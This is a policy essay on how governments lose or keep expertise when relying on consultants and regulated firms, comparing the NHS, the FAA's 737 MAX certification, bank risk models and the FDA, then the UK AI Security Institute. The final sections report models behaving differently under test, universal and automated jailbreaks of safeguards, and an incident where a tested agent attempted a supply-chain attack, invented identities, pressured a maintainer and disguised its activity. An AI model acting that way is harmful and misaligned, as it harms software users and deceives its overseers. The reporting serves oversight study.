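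These tests are inconclusive. The published models do not control for lasting differences between trusts, such as old buildings that are expensive to run and also give managers a reason to seek advice. *Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023), a later study by much the same team, found in several models that less efficient trusts did spend more on consultants. A trust whose unit costs were 10 points higher spent roughly a sixth more. In other models the link was not significant.

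Efficiency is also a poor measure of skill. A hospital can treat patients cheaply while its managers forget how to plan a new ward.

### Whether one contract leads to another

Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The management consultancy effect*, used the same hospital data to ask whether consultants create demand for more consultants, which they call *demand inflation*. They found that a trust's spending in one year strongly predicted its spending in the next. In their simplest model, the relation is

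$$x_t = a + 0.59\,x_{t-1}$$

where $x_t$ is this year's spending on consultants, $x_{t-1}$ is last year's, and $a$ stands for everything else in the model, such as the trust's size.

If a trust spends an extra £1 million on consultants in one year, the equation predicts an extra £590,000 the year after, then about £350,000, then about £200,000. If the link is causal, the original £1 million leads to about £1.4 million of further spending in total. That total would grow without limit only if the coefficient were 1 or more, and the estimates range from 0.52 to 0.59. "Persistence" would therefore describe this result better than "inflation".

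Even the persistence could have other causes. A trust in the middle of a five-year building programme, for example, will need advice every year whether or not its managers are losing skill. Sturdy and colleagues accept that their results are not absolute proof of causality. They also had only each trust's total spending, so they could not tell whether it kept hiring the same firms or buying help with the same tasks.

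The average NHS trust's spending on consultants almost trebled between 2008/09 and 2013/14. The model cannot explain this growth because it excludes whatever raised or lowered spending in all trusts in a given year. In central government, the National Audit Office compared four sources of data, and all four show spending falling between 2021-22 and 2022-23, after rises that it links partly to Brexit and the COVID-19 pandemic. Departments evidently can cut back after an emergency, but the figures do not show whether they had kept the skills to do the work themselves.

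In the hospital data, trusts that spent more on consultants also contracted out more of their non-clinical services, such as cleaning. An extra £1 million of consultancy spending was associated with a 1.3 percentage point increase in the share contracted out, which averaged 36 percent. Consultants may have recommended outsourcing, or managers who favoured outsourcing may also have favoured consultants.

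### Consultants alongside managers

If consultants replace a public body's own experts, a body that uses more consultants should end up with fewer managers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for this *hollowing out* in their 2023 hospital study, which covered an average of 125 trusts a year from 2008/09 to 2013/14. They found instead that trusts with more managers relative to their staff spent more on consultants, although the link was statistically weak under one of their two main methods. They concluded that managers and consultants are complements. Managers usually hire the consultants, and may use them to add expertise or to win arguments with doctors.

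Planners, analysts and other managers who do for their own hospital much of what consultants do had the opposite effect. For each extra percentage point of such people among a trust's managers, spending on consultants was about 4 percent lower. So in-house experts seem to replace consultants, perhaps because they can do the work, or because they see outsiders as rivals and keep them out. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy*, a summary of the team's research, recommends internal consultants partly because they keep valuable skills within the NHS. That is plausible, but the study measured spending and posts and did not test anyone's skills.

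The finding that consultants do not reduce the number of managers is weaker than it sounds. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of consultancy spending, but their estimate is so imprecise that they could easily have missed a real decline. The estimate implies that doubling the spending would cut managers from 2.2 percent of staff to about 1.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from the loss of every manager to an increase of more than half.

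Counting managers would not measure the loss of skill that Mazzucato and Collington describe. A hospital could employ more managers than before but have them spend their time drawing up contracts and reading consultants' slides. An AI evaluation body could likewise grow while its staff moved from running their own tests to summarising developers' tests.

### Audits in Australia and Britain

Australia's finance minister, Gallagher (2023), published an audit of 112 public bodies for 2021-22. It counted outside labour equal to 53,900 full-time workers, alongside 144,300 public servants. Consultants were a small part of this outside labour, since outsourced service providers accounted for 68.9 percent. The total therefore measures how much work the government had given to outside workers, and is little guide to how much of its thinking consultants did.

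The Australian Department of Finance's *2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025) also points to a cause other than unlearning. It blames the previous government for using a "shadow workforce" to keep an artificial cap on the size of the public service. This is a government's verdict on its political opponents, but the mechanism is simple. If ministers limit staff numbers without limiting the work, departments have to buy labour from outside, however skilled their remaining officials are.

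Australia then brought work back inside. In 2023 it issued rules that reserve certain core work for public servants, and set up an in-house consultancy, which had 32 staff when the National Audit Office last counted. A year later, the public service had 18,747 more permanent employees and 2,285 fewer temporary ones. The Department of Finance estimates that the government converted 11,800 outside roles into public service jobs during its first term and saved A$5.3 billion on outside labour and other non-wage costs. These figures show that a government can reverse outsourcing quickly when it wants to, but they don't measure whether officials became more skilled. Hiring a contractor as an employee doesn't immediately add to that person's knowledge, though it does let the government keep what they learn afterwards.

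Britain also tried an in-house consultancy but closed it. The Government Consulting Hub opened in May 2021 with 70 to 100 staff, who advised departments for a fee. It also ran an online platform where departments could share methods and materials from consultants' past work. The Cabinet Office shut the hub in January 2023 to reduce the number of civil servants, and the platform closed too. The official guide to using consultants still referred to the hub in 2025. A limit on staff numbers had again done direct harm, because departments lost a store of knowledge they had already paid for, and any that later needed the same advice might have had to buy it again.

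The National Audit Office wants departments to write the transfer of skills into contracts, specify which skills they mean, and have consultants pass them on throughout a project instead of handing over documents at the end. It says civil servants should learn enough to keep an initiative going after the consultants leave. In *How can government get the best value from using consultants?*, Jones, a director at the audit office, adds that departments should review what consultants did and share the lessons across government, because otherwise "we risk paying twice for the same advice". The office gives no figures on how often consultants pass on skills.

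The British government could not easily produce such figures. Estimates of central government spending on consultants in 2022-23 range from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion, depending on the source. Because the data are inconsistent, departments cannot tell which skills gaps they repeatedly hire consultants to fill, and they would need to know this to find out whether they are caught in the loop.

In March, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in *Government's use of external consultants* (2026) that departments might relabel their spending on consultants instead of reducing it. The committee asked for a workforce plan by May that would identify the skills government lacks. In July, the National Audit Office was still pressing the Cabinet Office and the Treasury for better guidance on workforce planning (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'*).

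In the audit office's survey, 86 percent of 48 officials called consultants' contribution valuable, though most of these officials hire consultants and so were judging their own decisions. They and others still gave sensible reasons for using consultants. Departments need some specialised skills only occasionally, and pay limits make it hard to recruit people with others. The case for using consultants as extra staff at busy times is weaker, since both departments and consultants told the auditors that consultants add less value in that role.

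Britain's Health and Safety Executive used a mixed team of consultants and civil servants to set up the Building Safety Regulator, and told the auditors that this had worked very well. This is the organisation's own judgement, but the arrangement makes sense, because civil servants who build a system with consultants get some of the practice they would miss if the consultants built it alone.

### Competent buyers get better results

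The hospital studies don't show whether in-house skill improves results or is only correlated with better ones. Research on American government purchasing comes closer to an answer. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) combined records of federal contracts for services and construction with data on the competence of the offices that managed them.

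Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of certain employees to study how an office's competence affects its contracts. Simply comparing good and bad offices would mislead, because competent offices may get easier contracts. A death reduces an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts, so a change in results afterwards is better evidence of cause and effect. They found that greater competence led to fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018), estimated the effect of making every federal office as competent as NASA's, which ranked in the top tenth. Over 2010-2015, delays would have fallen by 7.2 million days in total and price renegotiations by $13.5 billion.

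A death also disrupts an office and upsets colleagues, so lost skill may explain only part of the measured effect. The earlier version found that cooperation within an office was a major factor, which suggests that the results depended on how people worked together as well as on what each person knew.

These officials chose suppliers, wrote contracts and checked the work rather than building anything themselves, yet their competence made a large difference to what the government got. This supports the idea that outside expertise is more useful to an organisation with expertise of its own. It also suggests that AI officials who never train a frontier model can get much more out of the companies that do, provided they are good at specifying and checking what they need. It is less clear how well the result carries over to judging risk, because an official who accepts a weak safety test may never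 find out that it was weak, whereas a late bridge is obvious.

### How far the comparison reaches

Consultants work for the government, which pays them and can replace them. The government is supposed to oversee AI developers, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. Aircraft makers, banks and drug companies are more like AI developers in this respect. Some of the differences between consultants and developers suggest that relying on developers would weaken government skills more than relying on consultants does, while others suggest it would weaken them less.

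A department can replace consultants it is unhappy with, but if a developer refuses to explain how it trained a model, a regulator cannot buy the answer from a rival. Reliance on technology suppliers may be a closer comparison than reliance on management consultants. Government Transformation's *NAO highlights critical gaps in Government digital procurement* (2025) summarises a British audit that found dependence on major suppliers and a persistent shortage of people skilled in buying digital services. A government in that position has less power to demand that the supplier teach its staff. It usually has no oversight contract with an AI developer, so it cannot make skills transfer a contractual duty.

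Reliance on developers is also harder to notice than reliance on consultants, because system cards are free. Auditors can add up consultants' bills, though imperfectly, and ministers can promise to halve them. If an evaluation body drops one of its own tests because the developer has published a similar one, its accounts will show a saving, and nobody will record a loss of skill. Lost practice is also harder to make up in AI because the field changes quickly.

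In other ways, developers are less likely than consultants to erode government skills. A consultant does work that officials would otherwise do, but a developer tests its models for its own purposes, whatever the government does. Public testers lose no practice when the government reads the results, unless it cuts their programme in response. Many governments also have little skill to lose, because they had no AI testers before developers began to publish their tests.

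Developers also lack the consultant's motive for keeping a client dependent. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi (2025), in *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector*, count sales-driven incentives among the problems of consultancy, since a firm profits when the client comes back. A developer earns no fee for helping a regulator. It may still prefer a regulator that cannot find fault with its tests, but that preference is obvious, and officials have more reason to be wary of a company they oversee than of an adviser they chose.

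The comparison with consultants fits best where a public body pays a private firm to design and run its AI tests. The firm's staff gain the experience of testing, and the body may need them again for the next model. The body can guard against this by having its own staff work on the tests from the start, keeping the code and raw results, and withholding the final payment until those staff have rerun a test without help.

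## Aircraft, banks and medicines: when firms produce their own safety evidence

Aircraft makers, banks and drug companies have long supplied most of the evidence that governments use to judge them. How regulators use that evidence, and with what results, varies greatly between the three industries. Aviation regulators commonly use *delegated assessment*, in which the regulated firm carries out safety checks on the regulator's behalf.

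### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it. The law lets the agency delegate parts of this work to qualified private individuals. For Boeing's designs, it relies on a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees, who are supposed to represent the FAA when they check a design against the rules. The FAA decides which checks to delegate, does the rest itself, and audits the unit.

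The FAA office that did this work for Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Only two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the job.

Most aviation authorities use delegation, not only the American one. It has coexisted with a very good safety record in the United States, where airlines had one passenger death in the ten years or so before the review. The reviewers concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays closely enough involved.

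### How a change to MCAS got past the FAA

The Boeing 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, was a new version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its larger engines affected how it handled in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It used data from a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air.

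Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. At the software's rate of 0.27 degrees a second, a single activation could now last about nine seconds instead of two. This made it much more important for pilots to notice and stop a false activation quickly. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds.

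*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, used internal Boeing documents to trace what the FAA knew.

| Date | What happened | What the FAA's reviewers lacked |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic" | The test result, which no rule required Boeing to report |
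| June 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim | The reason, which was to avoid "greater certification and training impact" |
| 30 March 2016 | Boeing managers approved the more powerful MCAS; hours later, an FAA official agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | News of the redesign, which the official had not heard about |
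| December 2016 to January 2017 | The FAA gave Boeing the final approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, which it had earlier kept for itself | A full picture of what the software could do |

A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the 2013 plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency. In 2015 another authorised employee asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could activate MCAS. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, when false data from one sensor activated the software repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

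Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of MCAS's wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded system in test flights. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned the wider range. But Boeing did not update the certification plans, and the descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents that went to different groups. So some people at the FAA knew parts of the story, but those who judged the safety analyses and the manual did not know enough. Cohen and Levinthal's theory allows for such failures to share knowledge.

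The FAA received Boeing's analysis of MCAS's hazards too late to influence the design, and only in summary. The assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft.

The 2019 reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They were judging in hindsight, but Boeing had already built a safer version for its military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, could activate only once at a time, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. An engineer who compared the two aircraft would have had reason to ask why the airliner's version lacked these safeguards.

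Delegation may have caused the FAA's ignorance, or the agency may simply have been short of staff. The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more cautious, finding that FAA engineers may have lacked technical insight "due to lack of involvement". Mazzucato and Collington describe the same mechanism for consultants, and few official inquiries into any industry have come so close to reporting it. But neither report compares the engineers' skill with that of their predecessors, who delegated less, and a small office full of recent recruits might have missed the problem even if it had delegated less.

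The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had more expertise but less freedom to use it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". Boeing's procedures required the employees to try to resolve problems within their unit before taking them to the FAA's experts. Managers also overruled some of the FAA's own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

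The FAA's later draft review of how Boeing had presented MCAS found gaps in the information but no breach of the rules. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, likewise concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, even though the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator that checks only for compliance can therefore miss a danger that the rules do not mention.

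### What has changed in aviation

Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* recounts, but in December 2020 it ordered major changes. Its *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* has sections on oversight staff, the disclosure of safety-critical information, and an expert review of delegation at makers of large aircraft. The act also limits delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must run safety management systems with a confidential channel for employees' reports, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability*.

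The expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them. Congress has since added yearly training for people in such units, according to FAA testimony.

The FAA's certification of the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, suggests that the agency now does more of the work itself. It approved the design in August 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas in which it had understood too little about MCAS. This is the agency's own account, and the long delay had several causes, but Boeing also had to change the flight-control software and the pilot warning system.

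In another part of the process, the FAA has resumed delegating to Boeing. Besides approving a design, the agency requires a certificate that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whichever of them did the checking. In July 2026, it let Boeing issue all of them again.

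The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment because they let the FAA compare Boeing's judgement with its own on similar aircraft. The FAA could do this only because it still had inspectors who knew how to do the job. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, so the trial provides little evidence of how its staff will behave once the comparison stops. Skill at inspecting finished aircraft also does not show that anyone would notice a flaw in a new design.

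Factory inspections had needed attention anyway. The FAA limited Boeing's production after a panel flew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, and has since raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency is also delegating more work elsewhere. A revised order lets approved companies do some of the certification of pilots and other aviation staff, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association. Two of the watchdog's fourteen recommendations from 2021 remain open, including one to update the rule that let Boeing certify the MAX as a change to an old design.

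### Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the older, standardised approach, regulators set the percentages. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany applied from 2007, let banks with approved internal models estimate the risk themselves.

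The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The bank puts it into a formula that the regulators have fixed. Take a loan of €100 million to a company, due in two and a half years, on which the bank would expect to lose 45 percent in a default:

| How the bank assesses the loan | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Standardised approach, company without a credit rating | €8.0 million |
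| Own model, default probability of 1 percent | €7.4 million |
| Own model, default probability of 0.5 percent | €5.6 million |

If the true probability of default is 1 percent and the bank reports 0.5 percent, the bank needs a quarter less capital. Shareholders usually regard capital as expensive, so the bank has a reason to prefer the lower figure. The regulator approves the model in advance and can inspect it, but proving that one estimate is too low is hard. Among a hundred loans with a true default probability of 1 percent, there is a better than one in three chance that none defaults in the first year.

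In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined what German banks did with this freedom. They used loan-by-loan records from the central bank's credit register, which included both the banks' estimates and which borrowers later defaulted. Banks moved to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as regulators approved each model, so the researchers could compare loans a bank had assessed with its own model against loans from the same period still under the standardised approach.

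In an earlier version of the study, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than the comparison loans, yet required less capital. The under-reporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they under-reported, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the regulatory models estimated. If the under-reporting had been an honest mistake, the loans would have looked safe to the loan officers too. Some models may have been too optimistic simply because they relied on data from good years before the financial crisis, which began soon after the reform, but the comparison loans went through the same crisis.

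The German authorities had the raw data all along, since the records came from the central bank's own register. But they did not routinely compare the banks' predictions with later outcomes, and they lacked the several years of defaults needed to make that comparison informative.

Regulators have since done more checking of their own. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, published the results of a test in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolio. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, the differences between models could shift the ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though the effect was smaller for most banks. The comparison showed that the models could not all be right, even without knowing the true risk. From 2016 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks. The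 corrections increased the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines their required capital, by about 12 percent, or €275 billion.

The international rules agreed in 2017 also include a floor. Each bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models ($R_m$) and with the standardised approach ($R_s$), and then uses

$$R = \max(R_m,\ 0.725\,R_s)$$

If a bank's models give €60 billion and the standardised approach gives €100 billion, a 72.5 percent floor requires the bank to use €72.5 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in 2025, and it is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

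The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a misleading model, even if the supervisor never finds the error. But it is crude, because a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold capital as if they were riskier. Once the floor applies, making its lending safer reduces the bank's requirement only if the standardised approach recognises the improvement. Even with the floor, a bank with a misleading model can cut its requirement by more than a quarter.

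### Medicines and a regulator that reruns the analysis

Drug companies design, run and pay for most of the trials of their own products. They have as much reason as Boeing or a German bank to present the results favourably. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine a trial's plan before the trial starts, and the agency normally receives data on each patient when the company applies for approval. Its statisticians can then rerun the company's analysis or try a different one, while its inspectors visit trial sites to compare the data with patients' records. The company cannot sell the drug without the agency's approval.

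Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), explains how it became so strong. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, applications took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, repeatedly rejected the company's evidence as inadequate. By late 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

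Carpenter argues that the agency's power comes partly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, which its officials work to protect. Companies consult it years before they apply, because a refusal would cost them so much. The agency also helped establish the concepts that companies use, such as the sequence of trial phases and what counts as evidence that a drug works. It therefore influences the evidence before anyone collects it, whereas the FAA saw the hazard analysis for MCAS when the design was nearly finished.

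Regulators can find problems in a company's trial by examining patient-level data, as the FDA did with sulfinpyrazone, a drug already used against gout. Its manufacturer paid for a trial in people who had recently had a heart attack, and the published results showed a large reduction in sudden deaths. FDA officials Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger explained in *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial* (1980) why the agency still refused to approve the drug for this use. Its reviewers went through the records and found the classification of deaths as "sudden" unreliable. They also questioned the exclusion of 71 patients whom the organisers had judged ineligible after they entered the trial.

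| Patients counted | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis, without the 71 | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) |
| The 71 excluded patients | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) |
| Everyone who entered the trial | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) |

When the excluded patients are counted, the drug's advantage in overall deaths shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to 1.8, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Readers of the published article could not have worked this out without the missing deaths. The agency needed the records, staff who knew that exclusions can distort a trial, and the authority to act on their conclusion.

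Those advantages do not guarantee a good decision. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statistical reviewer and nearly all of its outside advisers thought the evidence insufficient. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely agency staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen, which discontinued the drug in 2024. The reviewer had found the weakness, so the agency still had the skill to judge the evidence, but its leaders chose another interpretation.

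### Fees, deadlines and drug safety

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its drug programme. In return, the agency agreed to targets for review times, originally 12 months for most applications and 6 for urgent ones. The fear is that an agency that depends on companies' money will be easier on their products.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the pre-deadline approvals. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data in the same journal.

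*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017), a later study of different drugs, found a similar pattern among 222 treatments that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems after approval were 1.9 times as frequent for treatments approved close to a deadline. But they were less than half as frequent for treatments approved within 200 days as for the rest, which is evidence against the idea that speed itself is dangerous. Reviewers may be less careful as a deadline approaches. Or difficult applications may both take longer and involve riskier treatments, in which case problems would cluster near the deadline even if reviewers were equally careful throughout.

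Studies comparing drug safety before and after 1992 have produced different results. Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry Funding of the FDA*, found no significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Frank and colleagues (2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years and counted both withdrawals and new warnings of the most serious kind. They found 21.2 such events per 100 drugs before the change and 26.7 after. Hastier reviews could explain the increase, but so could riskier drugs or better detection of side effects.

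Faster approval also helps patients who need the drug. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that the agency approved under the new system and later withdrew was about 56,000 years. The estimated gain is much larger than this loss, although the calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

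None of these studies isolates the effect of taking companies' money, because the fees and the deadlines were introduced together. The fees also paid for more reviewers, and Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that approval times fell as the agency's staff grew, whether fees or taxes funded them. The fees therefore increased the drug agency's *own effort*, the $M$ in the absorptive capacity formula, whereas delegation in aviation gave FAA engineers less chance to do the work themselves. This evidence gives more reason to suspect the deadlines than the fees.

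### What separates the cases, and where AI stands

| | Raw data | In-house reanalysis | Power to refuse | Stable test method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, in the case of MCAS | Boeing had it; the FAA received summaries | Little | Yes | For familiar parts, but less so for new software |
| Bank models, at first | Yes | Little | Yes | Partly: default is easy to define but slow to appear |
| Medicines | Yes, for each patient | Routine | Yes | Yes, the randomised trial |
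| Frontier AI | Mostly with developers | At a few evaluation bodies | Rarely, and hardly ever before release | No |

The FDA routinely reanalysed data in-house, while the FAA and German bank supervisors did not, and this may explain why medicines regulation worked better. European bank supervision also improved when the central bank started to do more reanalysis. The power to refuse cannot explain the better result, because all three regulators had it. The FAA could have withheld its certificate and German supervisors could have rejected a model, but neither knew that it had reason to. Access to raw data does not cleanly separate the cases either, since the German authorities had plenty.

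Three industries are too few to prove this, especially since they differ in many other ways. A drug is also easier to judge than an aircraft or a bank, because thousands of patients can take it under controlled conditions before it goes on sale. Without randomised trials, the FDA's statisticians might have had little data worth reanalysing.

Some public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, do in-house reanalysis for frontier AI. But developers hold almost all the transcripts, unpublished tests and training records. A public body that tests a model produces valuable raw data of its own, but it can't use that data to find out what a developer left out of a published score. Deciding how to count the questions that GPT-6 Astra declined to answer is much like deciding how to count the 71 missing heart patients. A drug regulator's statisticians would recognise the problem at once if they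 could see the answers.

The power to refuse is weaker for AI than in any of the three older industries. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but developers do not need its approval before release, and licensing has been proposed but not adopted. The American export control order of June 2026 shows that a government can stop a model by other means. But companies have no application to prepare under such an emergency power, so it gives them little reason to bring their evidence to a regulator years in advance, as drug companies do.

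The lack of a stable test method is the hardest gap to close. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that older forms of regulation assumed fairly stable technology and transparent processes, which AI doesn't offer. An approved drug keeps the same chemical and works the same way outside a trial, but a frontier model can recognise a test and behave differently, and its developer may change it or give it new tools between the test and the release. METR, for example, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Unless someone tells such testers what changed before the launch, they are in the same position as the FAA official who approved the pilots' manual without hearing about the new MCAS.

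## The UK AI Security Institute: skills built and access granted

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* sets out the original case for the institute, which is that governments cannot make good policy on AI until they understand the technology better than they did in 2023. Since then the institute has learned to test frontier models in its own way and draw its own conclusions, much as the American drug regulator's statisticians do with clinical trials. But it depends on companies for access to their unreleased models, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to stop providing it.

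### Staff, money and tools

The institute hired quickly at first. According to its progress reports, it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had passed 30 by May. It named more than forty contributors in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Some senior staff, such as Geoffrey Irving, had worked for developers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though companies pay more.

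The government launched the institute's predecessor, a task force, with £100 million in 2023. By September 2026 Bloomberg was describing the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The latest Budget added £500 million, which must pay for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no separate figure for the institute, so outsiders cannot tell how much its own work will grow.

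UK AISI said in November 2024 that it had spent thousands of hours in its first year building its own tests. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The institute also wrote Inspect, software that gives a model prompts and tools and scores what it does. Inspect has been free for anyone to use and modify since spring 2024. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other systems, and a tool for analysing transcripts.

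Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. Testers who use Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, can rerun each other's tests without rebuilding them, but a mistake in the shared code affects everyone who relies on it.

Some of the newer tools deal with a shortage of time. Suppose testers want to measure how often a model succeeds at a task, to within 10 percentage points and with 95 percent confidence. If $p$ is the true success rate, the number of runs they need is roughly

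$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.1^2}$$

To estimate a model's success rate with the same precision, testers need about 96 runs for a task it solves half the time but only about 35 for one it solves a tenth of the time. Running every task equally often therefore wastes computing on very easy and very hard tasks. In late summer 2026, the institute released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. When a developer allows only a few days for testing, these savings can determine whether testers finish in time.

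### What the tests of more than thirty models found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models, according to MLex (2025). Ilott and Leung had counted 16 in the institute's first year, so the institute tested at least 15 more in the next thirteen months. The pace hardly changed, but the count doesn't show whether the tests became more thorough.

The report also covers the models' safeguards, which the institute's testers could get past in every model, though this was becoming harder. DIGIT reported that the time they needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold increase.

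Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker but not a determined criminal group. In February 2026, two months after the report, the institute also introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one are a poor measure of a safeguard's strength.

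The findings on hacking went out of date too. In December 2025 models still struggled with realistic attacks that require success at several stages, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute kept running its tests, and within five months GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

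Evaluators, including the institute, usually cap the computing power an agent can use on a task. In 2026 the institute found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to move. An official who doesn't know the cap therefore can't learn much from a developer's score. The finding also casts some doubt on the institute's own trend lines wherever a low cap held a model back.

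### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026 the institute was trying out a new *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which an AI agent has to solve a security problem, such as finding protected data. To compare it with an existing range, the institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how the institute set up the test, which aimed to measure the most that the models could do. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine isolated from the institute's other systems. The agent had access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it and because it needed to download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner.

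On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 was trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

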